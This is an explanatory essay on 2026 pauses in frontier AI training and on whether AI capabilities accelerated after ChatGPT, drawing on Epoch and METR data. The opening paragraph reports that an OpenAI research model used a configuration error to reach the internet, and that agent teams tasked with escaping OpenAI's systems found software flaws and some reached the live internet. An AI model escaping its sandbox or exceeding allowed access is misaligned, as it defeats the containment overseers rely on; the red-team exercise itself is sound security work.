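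OpenAI stopped for a more immediate reason. In September one of its research models used a configuration error to reach the internet, and the company suspended training of its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. They found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and errors in OpenAI's own services, and some of the agents reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) appeared on 24 October, so for about three weeks most outsiders could not have known the pause was over.

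The White House chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September it published an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry, and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord encourages steps similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators, but companies can ignore it without breaking the law.

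On 30 November Amodei published a sequel, in which he revealed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, although there had been no incident. The delay was meant to protect the model against theft and to improve its alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend). Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), the company has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to working on safety and security, and more than 100 others are to follow. Smaller research runs continue and will make up for some of the delay.

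The pauses that people have asked for or carried out vary greatly in length:

| Pause | Length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's suspension of frontier training, September 2026 | 11 days | Finished |
| Anthropic's wait before using a new model to improve later ones | 14 days | Adopted as an experiment |
| Anthropic's delay to pretraining | At least 6 weeks | Due to end in January 2027 |
| The same kind of wait, made compulsory for all frontier laboratories | 60 to 90 days | Amodei's proposal to Congress |
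| Open letter of March 2023 | At least 6 months | No company took part |
| Amodei's aim in September 2026 | 1 to 2 years | No agreement |

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reposts a passage in which he says these companies rarely lead Chinese models by more than 6 to 12 months. The pause may well set Anthropic back, but the benefit to society is harder to see. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months or so, six weeks is about a third of one doubling, and Anthropic's rivals keep working during the pause.

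It is also hard for outsiders to confirm the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the day training begins. Tech Trenches still believes that something moved, because Anthropic's share prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in October, and a false statement there would be a legal risk. Embedded evaluators are meant to solve this problem. TheZvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues that the laboratories have so far let evaluators in but not given them everything an employee could see, partly to protect trade secrets.

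In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls on Congress to make such measures compulsory. He proposes a law based on risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a generally slower pace at the frontier. He would let states go further than the federal law in most areas. In an earlier essay, he worried that the first policy actions were at least a year behind the technology.

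OpenAI replied within hours. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligent systems become relative to people. To set the limits, the company suggests using perplexity alongside other tests, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss from the scaling laws:

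perplexity = e^loss

A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, which means the model's uncertainty about the next token is, on average, the same as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before going below each agreed loss level.

Companies can measure and predict perplexity precisely. But as the forecasters of 2022 discovered, it is a poor guide to when a model will acquire a particular ability. A model could stay within a limit on perplexity and still have a dangerous skill, which is presumably why OpenAI wants other tests as well. Companies would also have to agree on which text to use for the measurement and how to divide it into tokens, since both affect the result.

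### The case against slowing down

Some opponents think a slowdown would mostly help the companies that are asking for it. If the largest laboratories agree to pause, or persuade governments to write rules that only they can afford to follow, smaller firms may never catch up. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, cites critics who say a freeze would strengthen the leaders just as many others are closing the gap. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a blog post, notes that it is convenient to ask competitors to stop while billions of dollars in revenue keep coming in. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) asks whether the companies are retreating for strategic reasons.

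It is reasonable to suspect the companies' motive, but slowing down could still be a good idea, because a company can profit from a rule that the public also needs. The details of the rule matter more than the motive. A limit on the pace of AI development that applies only above a very high level of training compute would not affect most small firms, but one that gives the leading companies a say in who may join them would let them keep competitors out, as critics fear.

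Others object that a slowdown would lead to preventable deaths and less prosperity. Amodei makes this argument against a full stop. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, each year of delay would also mean the deaths of people whom faster progress would have saved. He also calls a pause infeasible, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. OpenAI writes that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power, and it says its September pause had a "real competitive cost".

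TheZvi disputes the point about authoritarian states. He thinks the American lead over China is large enough to allow more caution, and that the United States has other ways to restrain China, such as controls on advanced chips. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everybody. If so, Amodei's objection is to how a pause would work in practice; otherwise, he must think the benefits outweigh the danger even when no rival can take advantage.

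A more technical argument against a pause is that it could make later progress more abrupt. Altman made this argument in his essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond* in February 2023, a month before the open letter. If companies stopped training larger models but kept buying chips, they would end the pause with far more computing power than they had used for their last models, and could jump ahead at once. Society would then face one large advance instead of several smaller ones, with less chance to learn along the way. Companies could accumulate few extra chips in six weeks, but a pause of a year or two could lead to a large jump unless it also limited chip purchases.

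## Whether AI progress itself sped up after ChatGPT

Researchers have put successive AI models on a common scale, and the scores show no lasting speed-up around ChatGPT's launch. Many of the people who grew alarmed in 2023 believed that AI had started to improve faster, but they had little to check this against at the time because benchmarks kept becoming too easy for new models. The scores do show a speed-up in 2024, most likely because laboratories began training models to reason at length before answering. Evidence of a further speed-up at Anthropic in 2026 is less certain.

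### A common scale for models from different years

One benchmark can't track progress for long. A poor model and a terrible one both score 0% on a hard test, while a good model and a superb one both score 100% on an easy test. Epoch AI gets around this by combining about 40 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which works much like a chess rating. Each model has one number for its capability, C. Each benchmark has one number for its difficulty, D, and another, a, for how steeply scores rise as models improve. The expected score is roughly

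score = σ(a × (C − D))

where σ is the S-shaped function from ChatGPT's reward model. Statistical software finds the values that best match all the published results.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 120 and a slope of 0.2. A model with a capability of 110 should score 12%, one at 120 should score 50%, and one at 130 should score 88%. At 150 the expected score is 99.8%, so strong models all score about the same and a harder benchmark is needed to compare them. Results from models tested on both benchmarks make it possible to place the two on the same scale.

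The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch sets it by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (August 2025).

### GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the year after

Epoch normally leaves models from before 2023 out of the index, because too few benchmarks covered them. For a study of long-run trends, Epoch AI relaxed this rule and scored 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. Each model below set a new record:

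| Model | Date in Epoch's data | ECI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | January 2022 | 110.0 | 93.9–127.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 | 104.3–122.2 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 114.6–132.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.6 | 118.3–131.0 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | 142.3 | 139.9–143.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | 154.0 | 151.5–158.4 |

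The record score in Epoch's data rose by 7.2 points in the year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which includes ChatGPT's launch. It rose by only 0.8 points over the next year, while public alarm was growing. The largest single step, 8.7 points, came with GPT-3.5 in early 2022, around the time the Metaculus forecast dates began to move sharply earlier.

That last result depends on which version of GPT-3.5 Epoch scored. OpenAI kept changing the model, and Epoch doesn't specify the version in its entry, which is dated 15 March 2022. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from November 2023, has its own entry, with 117.2 points. If the scores came from the version OpenAI launched as ChatGPT, Google's PaLM held the record in mid-2022, with 114.6 points. GPT-3.5 would then have beaten it by only 4 points in November, and GPT-4's 7.2-point gain would be the largest step in the data and would have taken fifteen weeks instead of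 a year.

The scores are also rough. The intervals for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overlap, although GPT-4 clearly did better when OpenAI gave both models the same exams. Epoch AI gives the June 2023 version of GPT-4 only 121.9 points, almost four fewer than the March version. With the June score, the record rises by 3.2 points in the year up to GPT-4 and by 4.7 in the year after, so the year that looked quiet with the March score becomes the faster of the two. Epoch AI advises caution with any score from before 2023.

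None of these readings shows a lasting increase in pace starting with ChatGPT. At most, they are consistent with a few months of faster progress in the winter of 2022, followed by a slow year.

### The bend in 2024

To look for a change of pace, Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the record scores, trying 5,000 dates for the point where they meet. The best fit puts that point on 8 April 2024. The record rose by about 8 points a year before then and about 15 a year afterward. A ten-point gain takes more than fourteen months at the earlier rate and less than eight at the later one.

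Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch used two standard tests that penalise the extra complexity. When it redrew the data at random 2,000 times, two lines still scored better than one in 90% of cases on one test and about 80% on the other. Across the redrawn data, the 90% range is 1.3 to 3.1 times for the size of the speed-up and 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 for its date. ChatGPT launched several months before that period, but GPT-4 was released only three days before it.

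Epoch connects the speed-up with reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to write out long chains of working before they answer, usually on problems whose answers a computer can check. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1-preview, in September 2024, after Epoch's entire date range. This may be because Epoch's method fits two lines that have to meet. They can't represent a sudden jump, so a jump in late 2024 would make the bend appear earlier. But some of the speed-up may have come before reasoning models. The record rose by 5 points between GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 and Gemini 1.5 Pro in May, and neither was a reasoning model.

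### Time horizons

METR's time horizon, which rests mostly on software tasks, shows a similar pattern. Epoch's data include these results for a 50% success rate:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 19 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 hours |

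The horizon doubled about every six and a half months between GPT-3 and GPT-4, every eight-plus months between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and every four-plus months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Estimates from pairs of models are crude, especially the last one, since the interval for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon runs from under 2 hours to about 20. When Epoch applied its two-line method to the horizons, it found a speed-up of about 40% in October 2024. On this measure, too, progress didn't get faster in the year after ChatGPT.

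METR's early estimate was a doubling every seven months, or growth of about 3.3 times a year. METR noted that the pace might have increased in 2024, but it had only six data points. After METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, its figures implied growth of about ten times a year, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post on the update. The post predicts a slower pace from 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable part of the computing budget, because a large budget is far harder to multiply by ten than a small one.

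### Eight curves and four measures

With enough curves to choose from, someone can make any set of past scores look like an acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore tested eight curves on data that had not been used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the earlier models, checked how well it predicted the next six months of releases, then added one more model and repeated the test. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola, which rises to infinity on a definite date. Epoch tried them on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine learning problems.

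There was strong evidence of a speed-up on three of the four measures. The best predictor across those three was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that bend upward did almost as well, so we can't tell from the data whether the faster pace will hold steady or keep increasing.

WeirdML showed no speed-up. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions labs have recently been training their models for. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change could have been missed.

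Almost all of the data in this comparison start in 2023, so it provides little evidence on whether ChatGPT's arrival marked a change. It is mainly useful for explaining 2024, and even that explanation is loose. Within a few months, laboratories let models use more computing power on each answer, relied more on reinforcement learning and had models write out their reasoning. Epoch can't separate the effects of these three changes.

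### Doubts about the speed-up

How much faster AI improved depends on the unit. METR's horizon grew by 13 minutes in the fifteen months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then by 270 minutes in the next seventeen months, to Claude Opus 4.5. The pace became about eighteen times as fast in minutes, but about twice as fast in doublings. Neither unit is the correct one, though the ECI's unit has a clearer basis, since on any one benchmark each extra point multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same amount. But a rise from 50% to 73% equals a rise from 88% to 95% on that scale, and the two may not be equally hard to achieve or equally useful. Stretching the lower part of the ECI scale could remove the bend altogether.

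The agreement between the ECI and METR's horizon is also weaker support than it seems. Both score many of the same models and lean towards tasks whose answers a computer can check. Companies train their models on such tasks, so the two measures could rise together without a similar rise in other abilities.

Epoch says that the three measures showing a speed-up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, and that AI may have improved less at other work. Most conversations with ChatGPT concern practical advice, information and writing, so people who use it for these purposes may have noticed a large change in 2022 and very little in 2024.

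I find the speed-up in mathematics and code convincing despite these doubts, since it appears with several methods and in tests on unseen data. I see much less reason to think AI as a whole began to improve twice as fast.

### Google's alarm and Microsoft's money

The launch could still have sped up later AI progress by starting a race between companies. The *New York Times* reported in December 2022 that Google's managers had declared a "code red" within weeks of the launch and moved teams onto new AI products. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, openly wanted to compete with Google and said he wanted people to know that "we made them dance". In April 2023 Google merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind.

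Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. In January 2023 it announced a much larger investment, which the press put at about $10 billion. ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 can't have started those negotiations, because the *Wall Street Journal* had reported in October that the two companies were in advanced talks.

Spending on data centres took longer to rise. These are the approximate totals for capital spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta. The figures up to 2024 come from the companies' accounts, and the last two from a 2026 report by Tom's Hardware:

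| Year | Capital spending by the four companies |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $150 billion |
| 2023 | $150 billion |
| 2024 | $230 billion |
| 2025 | $410 billion |
| 2026 (planned) | $725 billion |

Total spending hardly changed in the year after ChatGPT, partly because Amazon was spending less on warehouses. A data centre also takes a year or more to build. Extra money from the race therefore could not have done much for the models of 2023, but it could have helped those of 2024 and later, when the measured pace increased.

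It is harder to judge whether the race would have started anyway. OpenAI's rivals already had similar systems. DeepMind had kept its chatbot Sparrow private, and Anthropic says that it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Somebody may have been bound to release a chatbot soon. But both laboratories were holding back before OpenAI's launch, and within four months of it, Anthropic and DeepMind's owner, Google, had chatbots on the market. The launch probably made the race start earlier, but nobody can say by how many months or years.

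### The case for gradual release

In *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, Altman argued that releasing OpenAI's models step by step would give people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. People learn more from using a system than from reading about it, and developers learn from how people misuse it. On this view, a laboratory that worked in secret for ten years and then released something far more powerful would leave everyone else with no time to prepare.

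The difficulty is that a release can also bring the danger closer. OpenAI knew this, since the forecasters it hired before GPT-4's release had predicted that a later, quieter launch would reduce the acceleration. The two effects pull in opposite directions on slack. Suppose a safeguard takes ten years, the need for it will come in 2040, and without a public launch nobody would start work until 2028. The slack is then two years. If a launch makes people start in 2023 but brings the need forward to 2037, the slack rises to

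2037 − 2023 − 10 = 4 years

If the race brings the need forward to 2034, the slack falls to one year, and society would have been better off without the launch.

There is good evidence that governments started preparing earlier because of ChatGPT. China published draft rules within five months of the launch, and Britain set up its taskforce at about the same time. It is unknown how much the launch changed the date by which preparations are needed, so OpenAI's argument can be neither confirmed nor dismissed. The argument also holds only where institutions use the extra time, and the US Congress, for example, has yet to pass a general law on frontier models.

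### Money and methods

If the race sped up progress mainly by paying for larger training runs, the models that improved most should have used far more computing power. Epoch's estimates suggest otherwise:

| Model | Released | Training compute (GPT-4 = 1) | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1 | 5 minutes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 0.16 | 18 minutes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 0.19 | 27 minutes |
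| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 24 | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 | 137 minutes |

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained V3 with about a sixth of GPT-4's compute, and V3's horizon was more than three times as long as GPT-4's. DeepSeek then turned V3 into R1, a reasoning model, with relatively little further training. GPT-5 used perhaps three times as much compute as GPT-4, and its horizon was about 26 times as long. xAI used far more compute than OpenAI and got a slightly shorter horizon. Some of the compute figures are little better than informed guesses, but even the low end of Epoch's range for GPT-4 is more than twice Epoch's figure for V3.

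Bengio, Clare and Prunkl report in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from more than 100 fields, rose from about 5% to about 25% during 2025. They say this and similar gains came largely without larger training runs. Epoch AI estimates that better software cuts the training compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of about six each year. If a company also quadrupled its compute in a year, better software would account for a little over half of its total gain, counted in doublings.

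But besides training compute, the money paid for researchers, thousands of smaller experiments and the computing power that reasoning models use each time they answer. Without those experiments, laboratories might have found the new methods later. The basic ideas were older than the race, and Google's Minerva was already writing out its working and choosing among many answers in June 2022. Money from the race more likely helped laboratories develop such ideas quickly than come up with them.

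### AI that speeds up AI research

AI itself may be a newer cause of faster progress. On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which gives the results of its eleven weeks inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's researchers held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

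METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before.

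The baseline begins just before the speed-up Epoch found in 2024, so METR is not simply counting the speed-up from reasoning models again. But it would be wrong to multiply the two speed-ups, because Anthropic's index draws on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, warns that Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

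Anthropic's own earlier statements had stopped short of a doubling:

| Assessment | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's risk report, August 2026 | Less than 2 times |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | At least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR, Anthropic's models including unreleased ones | 1.9 times |
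| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The September figure comes from TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku document because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. TheZvi concedes that, with public models alone, one could argue that progress had jumped once in the spring of 2026 and otherwise kept its old pace. Todd had considered that spring's releases in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and judged it too early to tell.

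The August figure is closer to METR's than it looks. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by July. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97, just under 2, from the figures in the private version of the August report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold at that point.

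On 10 November, Anthropic changed its position and told investors that it had met the threshold. The threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI, and AI to be a plausible cause of much of the increase. Zinner explains that the company based this claim on what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. In the same filing, Anthropic admits that it has previously failed to notice an acceleration until after it had happened.

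### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though with a lot of uncertainty. If Anthropic's pace is now 1.9 times the old one, it would be about 1.2 times without AI's contribution. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, before AI's share grew.

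Anthropic's staff report much larger effects. In informal polls, users of the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, they could fit with a mere doubling of progress. Suppose AI makes a share f of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. The overall speed-up is

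1 / ((1 − f) + f/12)

which equals 2 when f is about 55%. The other 45% might be waiting for experiments to finish or deciding what to try next, and it would then take up most of everyone's time.

There are several reasons to doubt the doubling. Reasonable changes to METR's analysis move the benchmark estimate between 1.1 and 2.9. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that the pace between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the past year look faster by comparison. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is measurement error, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

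Anthropic's redactions also mean that outsiders can see only the weaker part of the evidence. Based on what METR could publish, some acceleration at Anthropic is likely, a doubling there is plausible, and a doubling across the whole industry has much less support.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, goes further. Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. She warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The arithmetic of compounding explains why such forecasts can be so short. If the first doubling of research speed takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total time for any number of doublings is less than

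12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months

Real research would hit a limit long before the end of that series, such as a shortage of chips or data, or experiments that can't run any faster. METR saw no evidence of a serious limit in the next twelve months. But METR changed its view of the possible limits several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, and it is not confident in its current view.
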